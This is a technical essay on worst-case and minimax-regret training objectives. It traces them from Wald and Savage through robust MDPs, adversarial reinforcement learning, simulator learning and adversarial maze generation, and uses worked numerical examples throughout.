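# What worst-case and regret-based training objectives guarantee about model behaviour

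## Three ways to choose a policy under uncertainty

A training objective is the quantity that a machine-learning procedure is designed to maximise or minimise, and it determines which of the systems the procedure could produce counts as best. If the designers knew exactly what situation the system would face, they could choose whichever system does best there, but usually they don't know. A robot may encounter floors with less grip than those in its simulator, people will send a language model requests that nobody foresaw, and an opponent may search for a position that a game program plays badly. The designers therefore have to decide how far a good result in one situation can make up for a bad result in another.

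Decision theorists had worked out the main rules for choosing a policy under uncertainty by the early 1950s. A designer can maximise the average result, maximise the worst result, or minimise the largest gap between the result and the best one attainable in the same situation. These rules often lead to different systems, with different guarantees about behaviour on inputs that are rare or chosen by an adversary.

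### Policies, levels and regret

A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, that maps what a system observes to what it does. A trained model is a policy. A *level* is one fully specified situation that a policy may face, such as a maze with its walls and goal in place. The policy collects rewards as it acts in a level. The *return* is the total of these rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. The *value* of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, written $V_\theta(\pi)$, is its expected return in that level.

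The *expected-value objective* needs a fixed distribution $D$ over levels:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim D}\,[V_\theta(\pi)]$$

Domain randomisation, the common practice of training a robot in simulators with randomly drawn settings, is a method of this kind. The *maximin objective* does without probabilities. It needs only an *uncertainty set* $\Theta$, the set over which the worst case is taken:

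$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\theta\in\Theta} V_\theta(\pi)$$

Many machine-learning papers call this "minimax" because they minimise the largest loss instead of maximising the smallest gain. The members of $\Theta$ can be whole levels, physical dynamics, data distributions or reward functions.

*Regret* is the best value attainable in a level minus the value the policy obtains there, and the *minimax-regret objective* makes the largest regret as small as possible:

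$$R_\theta(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V_\theta(\pi') - V_\theta(\pi), \qquad \min_\pi \; \max_{\theta\in\Theta} R_\theta(\pi)$$

Under both worst-case objectives, the search for a policy includes a second search, which finds the level that is worst for each candidate policy. The procedure that runs this second search is called the *adversary*. It may be an exact calculation, another neural network or a team of people.

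A small table shows how the three objectives differ. Suppose there are three candidate policies, and the one chosen will face an ordinary level with probability 0.94, a rare level with probability 0.01, and a hopeless level, where a policy can earn almost nothing, with probability 0.05.

| Policy | Ordinary | Rare | Hopeless | Average value | Worst value | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
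| Habit | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9.40 | 0 | 8 |
| Versatile | 9 | 8 | 0 | 8.54 | 0 | 1 |
| Timid | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.95 | 1 | 8 |

Habit has the highest expected value. Switching to Versatile would lose one point in the ordinary level, or 0.94 on average, and gain eight points in the rare level, or only 0.08 on average. With the probability of the hopeless level held at 0.05, the rare level would need a probability above about 0.106 for Versatile to have the higher expected value.

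Maximin picks Timid based solely on scores in the hopeless level. Timid scores seven points lower than Versatile in the ordinary level and six lower in the rare one, but one point higher in the hopeless level, where only one point was available.

A policy's regret on a level is the best attainable value minus the policy's own value. The best attainable values on the three levels are 10, 8 and 1, so the regrets are 0, 8 and 1 for Habit; 1, 0 and 1 for Versatile; and 8, 6 and 0 for Timid. Versatile has the lowest worst-case regret because it is never more than one point short of the best policy for the level.

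### Laplace, Wald and Savage

The oldest rule for choosing without known probabilities is the principle of insufficient reason. If nothing suggests that one possibility is likelier than another, the chooser treats them all as equally likely and maximises the average. Jacob Bernoulli stated an early version, but decision theorists usually name it after Laplace. In the table, the rule would select Versatile, which averages 5.67 against Habit's 3.33.

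Abraham Wald, whose *Statistical Decision Functions* appeared in 1950, wanted a rule for statisticians who thought of probability as a long-run frequency. They saw no sense in assigning probabilities to unknown facts, even equal probabilities, so Wald proposed judging each course of action by its worst outcome. Leonard Savage proposed the regret-based version in 1951. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) avoided the word "regret" as "charged with emotion" and used "loss" for the same formula. Wald had used "loss" for negative income, so the word can have either meaning in the older literature.

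Savage argued against plain maximin with the example of a ladder that may be defective. Replacing the ladder has value −1 either way. Using it has value 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective. Under maximin, the owner replaces the ladder whatever an inconclusive test shows. Suppose, for illustration, that a free test passes every sound ladder and catches nine in ten defective ones. Using the ladder only if it passes, and replacing it otherwise, has value 1 when the ladder is sound and −1.9 when it is defective. Replacing it untested has value −1 in both cases, so maximin selects replacement. But the worst regret is 0.9 for relying on the test and 2 for replacing the ladder untested, so minimax regret selects the test. Savage called the maximin form "utterly untenable for statistics" because evidence has no effect on the choice. The same objection applies to using maximin to choose any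 policy whose purpose is to respond to what it observes.

Milnor (1951) used axioms instead of such stories in *Games Against Nature*, a RAND memorandum that appeared in print in 1954. He listed properties that one might want from any rule of this kind and worked out which rules have which. Insufficient reason, maximin and minimax regret all rank every policy, give the same answer however the levels are labelled, and prefer a policy that does better in every level. They differ in how they respond to three changes to a problem that arguably should not affect the ranking of the existing policies.

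| Change to the problem | Insufficient reason | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer one more policy | ranking stays | ranking stays | ranking can change |
| Add the same bonus to every policy in one level | ranking stays | ranking can change | ranking stays |
| Split one level into identical copies | ranking can change | ranking stays | ranking stays |

No rule with the shared properties can pass the test in every row. Milnor showed that insufficient reason is the only rule with those properties that passes the first two tests, and it fails the last one.

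Equal weighting fails if the ordinary level is split into nine identical levels. With all eleven levels weighted equally, Habit overtakes Versatile by 90 points to 89. The same problem affects designers who sample a simulator's settings uniformly, because the weights depend on how somebody happened to write down the settings. Designers who have real probabilities avoid it, since the copies then share the original level's weight. Maximin fails if every policy gains 10 points in the hopeless level. The differences between policies in each level stay the same, but Versatile now has the best worst case, 8, against 2 for Timid.

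That second failure is the usual complaint against maximin, that one level in which everything goes badly can determine the choice. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, gave the example of a firm whose payoffs in a recession are all lower than its payoffs in a boom, so only the recession payoffs affect the maximin choice. They also showed that Milnor's axioms do not require this, because a rule based on the good states alone satisfies the same axioms when the payoffs possible in good and bad states do not overlap. Maximin's extreme pessimism in such problems therefore needs a separate justification.

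These rules reappeared in machine learning as ways to generate training levels. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, matched insufficient reason with domain randomisation, Wald's maximin with an adversary that minimises the policy's reward, and Savage's rule with an adversary that maximises regret.

### How an unchosen policy can change the choice

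Minimax regret fails the first row of Milnor's comparison. We can see why by adding a fourth policy, Gamble, to the table, with values −2, 0 and 12. No one would choose Gamble for its average, which is −1.28, or for its worst case. But it raises the best attainable value in the hopeless level from 1 to 12, which changes every other policy's regret in that column.

| Policy | Regret, ordinary | Regret, rare | Regret, hopeless | Worst regret |
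|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 0 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Versatile | 1 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Timid | 8 | 6 | 11 | 11 |
| Gamble | 12 | 8 | 0 | 12 |

If we must choose a single policy without randomising, adding the new policy changes the minimax regret choice from Versatile to Timid, even though Versatile's values have not changed and the new policy itself is not chosen. Expected value still picks Habit, and maximin still picks Timid.

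Herman Chernoff made this objection in 1954, and Savage retold it as a conversation with a butcher, in which the customer says, "Seeing that you have geese, I'll take a duck" instead of a chicken. The critics hold that whether Versatile is a better choice than Timid should depend only on those two policies. In machine learning, the options are whatever class of policies the designers count as attainable. A bigger network or a longer training run can enlarge that class and so reverse the ranking of two finished models, even though neither model has changed.

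This dependence has a limit. One of the axioms Puppe and Schlag use to characterise minimax regret is a weaker form of independence, under which adding an option does not change the ranking of the others as long as the new option is not uniquely best in any state. A new policy earning at most 10, 8 and 1 in the three levels would therefore not have changed the ranking. Gamble changed it because it beat the previous best return in one level.

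Savage accepted the point but didn't think it was fatal. He saw the rule as a rule of thumb for cases in which the chooser can't settle on probabilities, and said nobody claimed that it finds the best act. An ordering of acts that was consistent in every respect would practically amount to having those probabilities. The behaviour also looks less odd in a group. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might well compromise on duck after hearing that goose is available.

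Later defenders have gone further. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, used failures of this kind of independence to identify ambiguity in a decision-maker's behaviour. This treats menu dependence as a symptom of not having probabilities rather than a plain mistake. The rule is also in current use. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, focuses on minimax regret for public policy where the data leave a policy's effects only partly known.

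The switch has some justification. With Gamble available, a policy can earn 12 points on the level that seemed hopeless, so a policy that earns nothing there now forgoes 12 points instead of 1. That loss plainly should count if the designers are responsible for missed opportunities, but it is hard to see why it would if they are responsible for harm.

Savage also offered a test for whether to follow the minimax regret rule. The rule tends to be acceptable when its choice has a much smaller worst-case regret than the serious alternatives. With three policies, Versatile has a worst-case regret of 1 and its rivals have 8, so the case for choosing Versatile is strong. When Gamble is also available, Timid has the smallest worst-case regret at 11, but the others have 12, so there is almost no reason to follow the rule. Savage's opinion of all minimax rules fell over time, and the 1972 preface puts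 them among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistics of that period.

### When the worst-case rules agree, and when a coin helps

Maximin and minimax regret select the same policies whenever the best attainable value is the same in every level. If that common value is $c$, the regret in each level is $c - V_\theta(\pi)$, and

$$\min_\pi \max_\theta \,[\,c - V_\theta(\pi)\,] = c - \max_\pi \min_\theta V_\theta(\pi)$$

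so minimising the left side and maximising the worst value on the right are one problem. Wald regarded problems with a best income of zero in every state as the typical ones, and for this reason Savage took little credit for the regret version. Mazes that can all be solved for the same reward satisfy the condition. Add one maze with no route to the goal and the rules can part.

The two worst-case rules can agree on a poor answer. Savage discussed an example due to Herman Rubin in which someone estimates the bias of a coin from 100,000 tosses and the loss is the squared error. Knowing the true bias would bring the error to zero in every state, so regret equals loss and the two rules coincide. When the coin is exactly fair, the estimate they recommend is 0.64% better than the ordinary one, the observed proportion of heads. Once the true chance of heads is more than about 0.04 away from a half,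 the ordinary estimate is better, by 3.5% at a chance of 0.6 and by more beyond that. Both rules still select the other estimate because of its small advantage at a fair coin, where the ordinary estimate does worst.

Randomising between policies can improve the worst case under either rule, because the policies may do badly in different levels. It can't improve on the best policy's average, because a mixture's average value lies between those of the policies it mixes. Savage's smallest example is an even-money bet of one unit on an event. Taking the bet gives a regret of 1 if the event doesn't happen, and declining it gives a regret of 1 if it does. Deciding by a fair coin flip makes the expected regret one half in either case.

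Randomising makes a large difference in the table with Gamble. Choosing Habit with probability 14/51, Versatile with probability 12/51 and Gamble with probability 25/51 gives an expected regret of 6.12 in every level, compared with 11 for Timid. A different mixture of the same policies raises the best guaranteed value from 1 to 4.71. Neither mixture includes Timid, so Timid won in this table only because randomisation was not allowed. With the original three policies, mixing only reduces the worst regret from 1 to 0.99.

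These guarantees hold on average over the draw, so the mixture may still select Gamble on a particular draw and lose two points in the ordinary level. They also require that the level not respond to the draw, because an opponent who can see which policy was drawn is playing against that policy rather than the mixture.

Mixtures also make it possible to pursue a worst-case objective by training on averages. By von Neumann's theory of two-player games, a finite table like this one has a least favourable distribution over levels, and the best randomised maximin policy also maximises expected value under that distribution. Here the weights are 8/17 for the ordinary level, 1/17 for the rare one and 8/17 for the hopeless one. Under them, Habit, Versatile and Gamble all average 4.71 and Timid averages 1.53. An adversary that could find such a distribution would reduce the worst-case problem to maximising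 expected value, except that the right mixture of policies would still have to be chosen.

Minimax regret ignores how likely each outcome is, even when it allows mixing options at random. Savage imagined an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. The minimax regret choice is to decide by coin toss, though almost anyone in 1954 would have thought betting against obsolescence was a sound investment.

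### What a good average allows in rare cases

Suppose a policy's average regret over the distribution $D$ is at most $\varepsilon$, and let $A$ be a set of levels with probability $\alpha$. Regret is never negative, so the levels outside $A$ can only add to the average:

$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[R_\theta(\pi)] \;\ge\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[R_\theta(\pi)\mid \theta\in A] \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}[R_\theta(\pi)\mid \theta\in A] \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}$$

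The average alone gives no tighter bound, because a policy with no regret outside $A$ and a regret of $\varepsilon/\alpha$ everywhere inside it meets the condition exactly. An average regret of 0.1 therefore permits a regret of 10 on one level in a hundred. If values span only 10 points, the policy can fail completely on those levels, and the bound rules out nothing for any rarer set.

Habit has an average regret of 0.13, against 0.99 for Versatile, even though it earns nothing on a level that turns up once in a hundred times, where eight points were available. That level accounts for nearly two thirds of Habit's average regret. Minimising average regret is the same objective as maximising expected value here, because the average of the best attainable values is 9.53 whatever the policy. Switching from value to regret therefore doesn't protect performance on rare levels unless the objective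 is to minimise maximum regret rather than the average. The same arithmetic lies behind a theorem on how rare training levels can leave a policy with the wrong goal.

The word "regret" has another meaning, in online learning, that invites confusion at exactly this point. There a learner acts in $T$ successive rounds, and its cumulative regret is the total reward of the best single action, picked in hindsight, minus the learner's own total:

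$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t)$$

A good algorithm keeps this total growing more slowly than $T$, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero. Regret in Savage's sense compares one policy with the best policy for a single level, and running the policy for longer need not shrink it. Dennis and colleagues trace a line of work from Savage's rule to worst-case regret in bandit problems, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payouts. If the payouts have fixed odds and a whole run of $T$ rounds counts as a single level, the two definitions coincide. A bound on cumulative regret still limits only the total, so a regret of 1,000 over a million rounds, an average of 0.001 per round, is compatible with losing a full point in every one of a thousand rounds of some unusual kind.

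### Reading a guarantee

How useful a guarantee is in practice depends on what the exact optimum of the objective ensures, the set over which it ensures this, and how much of the guarantee still holds when training stops short of the optimum.

The exact optimum of expected value guarantees only that no other policy has a higher average value under $D$. The maximin optimum has the highest possible floor, which is the minimum value the policy achieves across $\Theta$. The minimax-regret optimum has a floor that varies by level. If the smallest achievable worst-case regret is $r^*$, the policy's value in every level of $\Theta$ is at least the best attainable value in that level minus $r^*$. Its average regret is therefore at most $r^*$ under every distribution on $\Theta$, including distributions that shift after training. This bound is not necessarily small, because a single policy often cannot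 observe which level it is in, yet its regret is measured against the best policy for that level.

These guarantees don't cover levels outside $\Theta$ or levels to which $D$ gives no weight. However, enlarging the set as a precaution can lower the floor. Without the hopeless level in the table, maximin would pick Versatile, with a floor of 8. With it included, maximin picks Timid, and the floor drops to 1.

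The *approximation gap* is how far a trained policy, or the adversary it trained against, falls short of the exact optimum. Under a worst-case objective, a policy whose largest regret is known to be within $\eta$ of $r^*$ has regret of at most $r^* + \eta$ in every level. Under an average objective, a gap of $\eta$ can come entirely from a rare set of levels with probability $\alpha$, where the average shortfall is then $\eta/\alpha$.

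A gap in the adversary's search is more serious, because the largest regret it has found is only a lower bound on the true maximum. If the adversary searched the ordinary and hopeless levels of the first table but missed the rare one, it would put Habit's worst regret at 1, the same as Versatile's, when it is really 8. Errors in the benchmark can also make regret look too small. If nobody had discovered Versatile, the best known value in the rare level would be Timid's 2, and Habit's regret there would appear to be 2 instead of 8.

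## Planning when the dynamics are uncertain

An adversary can find the worst case exactly in one well-studied setting, where a planner knows the goal but has only rough estimates of how the world responds to each action. For example, a hospital may have estimated from old records how patients respond to three treatments, or an engineer may have measured how often a robot's wheels slip. A policy that is optimal for the estimates can do much worse than expected if the true frequencies differ.

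The usual model for such problems is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of states, actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a table $P$ giving the probability of each next state $s'$. A *robust MDP* replaces the single table with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of tables, each of which is a level, and applies the maximin objective:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} V_P(\pi)$$

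Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea of planning with uncertain dynamics to 1973. Most later work builds on robust dynamic programming, published in 2005 by Iyengar and separately by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

### The robust Bellman equation

If the table is known, the best attainable value $v(s)$ from each state satisfies the Bellman equation, under which a state is worth the best action's reward plus the discounted average worth of the states that follow:

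$$v(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') \Big]$$

An adversary chooses the probabilities from the set $\mathcal{P}$. Under *rectangularity*, its choice for one state and action never restricts its choice for another, so $\mathcal{P}$ is a product of separate sets $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$, just as a rectangle is the product of two intervals.

Suppose the planner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the adversary picks a distribution $p$ from $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$. Whatever it picks, the worst it can do from the next state onwards is still $v(s')$, because the pick has used up none of its later options. Its best move is therefore to make the average of $v(s')$ as low as possible, which gives the robust Bellman equation:

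$$v(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,v(s') \Big]$$

This argument has a gap, because it lets the adversary choose again each time the planner returns to a state, whereas the robust MDP has one fixed table. Grand-Clément closes the gap by treating the adversary as a planner too. Against a fixed policy that looks only at the current state, the adversary faces an MDP whose actions are the distributions and whose rewards have the opposite sign. Every such MDP has an optimal policy that makes the same choice on every visit to a state, so the adversary does no better by choosing again.

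The equation is also easy to solve by repetition. If two guesses at $v$ differ by at most $d$ in every state, putting both through the right-hand side leaves them at most $\gamma d$ apart. Repeated sweeps therefore converge on a single solution, and with $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 sweeps cut the error a hundredfold. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that each sweep can still take a lot of computation, because it includes a minimisation for every state and action.

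If the solution has value $z$ at the starting state, the policy it yields has a value of at least $z$ under every table in $\mathcal{P}$. No policy has a higher worst-case value, because none can exceed $z$ under the table made up of the adversary's minimising choices. The guarantee applies to expected return, so a single unlucky run can return less than $z$.

The solution gives no floor for a table outside $\mathcal{P}$. Planners often build the set from data, for example by including every table within some distance of the observed frequencies. Grand-Clément shows that if such a set contains the true table with probability 95%, the floor holds with at least that probability.

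### What rectangularity costs

Rectangularity fails whenever one unknown quantity affects several states. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 only if a robot keeps its grip at the first step and slips at the second. The floor has a single unknown slip probability $p$, which is either 0.1 or 0.9. The chance of success is $(1-p)\,p$, which is 0.09 in both cases, so the true worst case is 0.09.

A rectangular adversary sets the slip probability separately at each step. It chooses 0.9 for the first step, where the robot needs grip, and 0.1 for the second, where it needs to slip. The chance of success is then $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. This is still a valid floor, because the rectangular set contains both real possibilities along with two impossible combinations. But it is only a ninth of the true floor, and the error compounds over longer tasks. With three such pairs of steps in a row, the floor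 would be too low by a factor of 729.

An overly low floor can also lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the robot could decline the task and receive a guaranteed 0.05. It should attempt the task, which is worth 0.09 under either slip probability, but the rectangular calculation makes it decline.

Letting the adversary choose new dynamics on every visit also removes any benefit from learning during a run. Grand-Clément describes a task in which the planner repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a reward and the other never does, but the planner doesn't know which. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy without memory can guarantee an expected return of 2.37 by choosing at random. A policy that sticks with its first action if it led to a reward, and switches if it didn't, guarantees 4.29 out of a possible 4.74. If the adversary could swap the two actions on every visit, memory wouldn't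 help and the guarantee would fall to 2.37.

Planners accept these drawbacks because general uncertainty sets make the problem intractable. Even calculating the worst case of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which no fast method is known. Grand-Clément's proof, adapted from work by Goh and coauthors, uses a network of cities in which the only reward comes from being in the starting city. The adversary chooses the routes, but the probabilities of arriving in each city must sum to one, as must those of leaving it, so it can't choose the routes out of each city independently. It minimizes the reward by delaying the return to the start as long as possible. The longest delay, in which the return comes only after every other city, is achievable exactly when there is a round trip that visits each city once, and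 deciding whether one exists is NP-hard.

Rectangularity removes constraints of this kind. Grand-Clément also argues that rectangularity is, in a certain sense, the weakest assumption that gives robust MDPs their convenient properties, so a planner who wants the recursion has few ways to make the adversary more realistic.

### Why regret is harder

Minimax regret is an obvious remedy for this pessimism. Regan and Boutilier (2009) and Xu and Mannor (2009) proposed it as a less conservative objective than maximin when only the rewards are uncertain. *Sampling Based Approaches for Minimizing Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, 2017) applied it to problems where the dynamics are uncertain too. Regret is harder to calculate in these problems because the dynamics affect both the policy's value and the benchmark it is measured against.

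Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, found a recursion for regret that resembles the Bellman equation. They worked with costs, but the same idea applies to rewards. Let $V^*_P(s)$ be the best attainable value from state $s$ under table $P$. The shortfall from taking action $a$ there is

$$g_P(s,a) = V^*_P(s) - \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*_P(s') \Big]$$

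and the policy's regret is the expected discounted sum of these shortfalls. The sum works because the benchmark that each step subtracts for the next state is added back one step later, which leaves only the best value at the start minus the policy's own value.

That cancellation requires the same table throughout. Suppose a robot on a riverbank can stop for a reward of 5, or go on to two bridges and pick one. Each bridge gives a reward of 10 if it is sound and 0 if it isn't, and the two are independent. The policy of going on and taking the left bridge has a regret of 10 if only the right bridge is sound, 5 if neither is, and 0 otherwise, so its worst regret is 10.

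The answer changes if the adversary can choose again at each step. At the riverbank it declares both bridges unsound, so going on adds 5 to the regret. At the bridges it declares the right one sound, so taking the left adds another 10. The recursion therefore gives a regret of 15, even though no policy can earn more than 10 in this problem. This happens despite the uncertainty set being rectangular, because the benchmark at the riverbank depends on the state of the bridges further on.

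Rigter and colleagues originally claimed that their method was exact for independent uncertainties (their term for rectangular sets). The paper's 2023 revision includes a corrigendum describing an error. According to Rigter's thesis (2023), *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, which reprints the paper, the error affects only independent uncertainty sets, so the approximations for dependent uncertainties and the experiments are still valid.

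With a short list of complete tables, a given policy is easy to evaluate, but the best one is still hard to find. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) proved in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* that the problem is NP-hard even for one deterministic policy without memory. They converted each logical formula into a set of MDPs that has a zero-regret policy exactly when the formula can be satisfied. A single MDP, by contrast, can be solved in polynomial time.

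Planners have therefore relied on approximations. In 2013 Ahmed and colleagues wrote the search for the best deterministic, memoryless policy as a mixed-integer program, which is exact but slow to solve. They also proposed a substitute for regret that is faster to compute. It adds up the differences between each action's immediate cost and the lowest immediate cost available in the same state. Because this sum ignores where an action leads, it can be zero even when the lowest-cost first action leads to a state where every action has a high cost.

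Rigter and colleagues instead limited how often the adversary may change the table. The adversary keeps one table for $n$ steps at a time, and the planner chooses a plan for those $n$ steps. In the slipping task, $n=2$ makes both steps share one slip probability. For dependent uncertainties, the method gives an upper bound on the policy's true worst regret over the listed tables, and multiplying $n$ by a whole number never raises the lowest bound attainable. The computation required can grow very quickly with $n$.

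The method was tested on medical treatment, rescue routes through a disaster area, and an underwater glider in forecast ocean currents. It generally had lower worst-case regret than the alternatives except the exact mixed-integer program, which took too long to be included on the medical problems. Longer plans substantially reduced the method's regret, and with larger $n$ it beat even that program, whose policies had no memory. The short-sighted substitute did poorly on all three problems with one-step plans. The planner had only 12 or 15 tables for each problem, but the method's advantage mostly persisted on 100 new ones, with smaller differences between methods in the glider problem.

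Some of the remaining regret comes from requiring one policy to serve every environment. Lutz and colleagues considered planners who learn which environment they face just before they start but can prepare only a few policies in advance, such as a rescue team with time to rehearse two plans. Across their benchmarks, going from one policy to two reduced regret the most, often to nearly zero.

### Learned adversaries

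All these methods keep a value for every state in a table. A robot with cameras and many joints has too many states for that, so deep reinforcement learning represents the policy as a neural network and improves it by gradient steps. Pinto and colleagues applied this approach to worst-case training in 2017 and called it *robust adversarial reinforcement learning*. One network controls the robot, and a second learns to disturb the robot in ways that reduce its reward. Training improves one network while holding the other fixed, then switches.

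The second network, a learned adversary, replaces the exact minimum in the robust Bellman equation. This removes the guarantee, because the adversary may miss the worst disturbance. Designers also have to decide how strong the disturbances may be, and according to Rigter's thesis, it is unclear how much power the adversary needs for a desired level of robustness.

Alternating gradient steps may also fail to settle. So, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a game in which the policy picks a number $x$ between −1 and 1, the adversary picks $y$ from the same range, and the policy's value is $xy$. The maximin choice is $x=0$, which guarantees 0. If both players take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time, then away from the limits of the range

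$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta y_t, \quad y_{t+1} = y_t - \eta x_t \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2)$$

so every step takes them further from the solution. If they take turns, they circle it without getting closer. A designer who stops training when $x = 0.5$ has a policy whose worst value is −0.5, even though the average of all the values of $x$ tried so far may be close to 0. In principle a designer could use the average by keeping old versions of the network and drawing one at random for each run, but the usual practice is to deploy the last version.

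Real training has the same difficulty. Such adversarial training is often unstable in practice, according to So and colleagues, who cite a 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues. With neural networks, the objective also lacks the convex-concave structure of the $xy$ game, so even the average has no proof of convergence.

### When some conditions admit no safe policy

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning also assumes that some policy can cope with the worst disturbance. Work by So and colleagues covers the case where no policy can. In their driving example, a parameter $\theta$ sets the road's grip and the car's starting speed, and a policy scores 0 if the car never crashes and −1 if it does. If the set of possible $\theta$ values includes a combination of ice and speed that makes a crash certain, every policy has a worst-case score of −1. All policies are then equally good under maximin,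 including one that never brakes on a dry road.

To fix this, they look for the largest set of parameters on which a single policy can always stay safe. Minimax regret over the full set would lead to the same policies, because every policy has zero regret where a crash is unavoidable, and elsewhere regret is 1 for a crash and 0 for staying safe. Either way, the designers need to know which parameters are *feasible*, meaning that at least one policy is safe there, and they don't know this in advance. The same problem arises when generating mazes for training, because some mazes have no solution.

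Because the dynamics in these problems are deterministic, one safe run proves that a parameter is feasible, whereas a crash may only mean that the current policy is poor. Feasibility-guided exploration, a method from So and colleagues, trains a classifier on both kinds of run but gives extra weight to the safe ones. It then draws training conditions from three sources: the original distribution, parameters not yet classified as feasible, and feasible parameters on which the current policy does badly.

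On simulated robots, cars and aircraft, the method covered over 50% more of the challenging conditions than the best existing method. In one task, a hopping robot had to recover over a small gap between two platforms. By the middle of training, the method was using a third of its samples on the gap, and the robot eventually learned to cross it safely. Removing the search for new feasible parameters sharply reduced coverage, and removing the rehearsal of difficult ones made training unstable.

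These results are success rates over many parameters, but the objective concerns the worst one. A policy that stays safe on 95% of feasible parameters still has a worst-case score of −1. The rates may also somewhat overstate performance, because the researchers counted a parameter as feasible only if at least one tested method stayed safe on it. Their convergence argument requires an exact adversary and a suitably shaped objective, and they say that proving convergence for the networks they trained is an open problem.

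The policy in this work also receives $\theta$ as an input, so it can brake early on ice and late on a dry road. A robot that cannot measure the grip of the floor has to compromise between conditions that look the same to it. There may be no single policy that is safe for every value of $\theta$, even if each value has a safe policy of its own.

### Training a simulator against its future user

A policy trained in a simulator can exploit the simulator's mistakes. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, apply the worst case to the simulator instead of the policy. With $M$ as the real environment and $\widehat{M}$ as the simulator, their objective is

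$$\min_{\widehat{M}} \; \max_{\pi} \; \big| V_M(\pi) - V_{\widehat{M}}(\pi) \big|$$

The adversary here searches for the policy whose value in the simulator differs most from its value in the real environment. If that difference is $\varepsilon$, the policy that is best in the simulator has a regret of at most $2\varepsilon$ in the real environment, because the simulator overestimates that policy's value by at most $\varepsilon$ and underestimates the value of the truly best policy by at most $\varepsilon$.

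Accurate single-step prediction gives only a weak guarantee about a policy's value. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Dann and colleagues' general bound on the error in that value is $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest error in any transition's probabilities. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a one-percentage-point error gives a bound of 100, which is the whole range of possible values. Their sharper bounds multiply the average error over the training data by a coverage constant $\kappa$, which limits how much more often any policy under consideration can visit a situation than the data do. If a policy can reach a situation that is missing from the data, no finite $\kappa$ exists and the guarantee does not apply.

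To improve coverage, they train a second policy whose reward is the simulator's prediction error, run it in the real environment and add what it encounters to the data. They prove that the simulator's largest error in estimating value is at most a constant times the highest total prediction error such a policy can collect. This bound holds in one direction only, although they call it a duality. The second policy may also spend its time on prediction errors that don't affect reward, such as those caused by static on a background television, which the original objective would have ignored.

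In the experiments, standard simulated control tasks stood in for the real environment. In five of them, the method reduced prediction error in sensitive regions, such as where a foot strikes the ground, by factors of 1.55 to 2.20. On the pendulum, average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while error in the sensitive regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081. The baseline in this test learned only from the original data, which under-represented the sensitive regions, so some of the gain may come simply from collecting better data.

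A second test gave both methods a million steps in the real environment, then trained new policies only in the resulting simulators. The new method's policies came close to the best real return in all four tasks, while the baseline's failed in three. The methods again differed in both how they collected data and how they fitted the simulator, so the result doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

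Dann and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of the training converges on average. The proof relies on the objective being convex in the simulator's transition probabilities, but it generally isn't convex in the weights of a neural network. In practice they had to limit the extra weight placed on adversarially chosen samples. On a simulated hopping robot, limiting it to a factor of 3 gave an error of 0.077 in the sensitive regions, compared with 0.140 for the baseline. Raising the limit to 10 increased the error to 0.119 and made the results vary more between runs.

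## Mazes generated by an adversary

The adversaries described so far disturb an existing task, but an adversary can also build the training tasks. Dennis and colleagues named the problem of generating such tasks *unsupervised environment design*. Developers write a simulator but leave some of its parameters free, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and an algorithm sets those parameters to produce the levels on which a policy trains. This suits cases where people can list what might vary but don't know how often each variation occurs. For example, someone whose robot picks objects out of a warehouse bin can say where the objects might lie without knowing which arrangements are typical.

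### Three ways to generate levels

The algorithm can take the current policy into account, so in general it is a function $\Lambda$ from a policy $\pi$ to a distribution over levels. Domain randomisation ignores the policy and samples uniformly, which corresponds to the principle of insufficient reason. The two adversarial versions pick a level to suit the policy:

$$\Lambda_{\text{return}}(\pi) = \arg\min_{\theta} V_\theta(\pi), \qquad \Lambda_{\text{regret}}(\pi) = \arg\max_{\theta} R_\theta(\pi)$$

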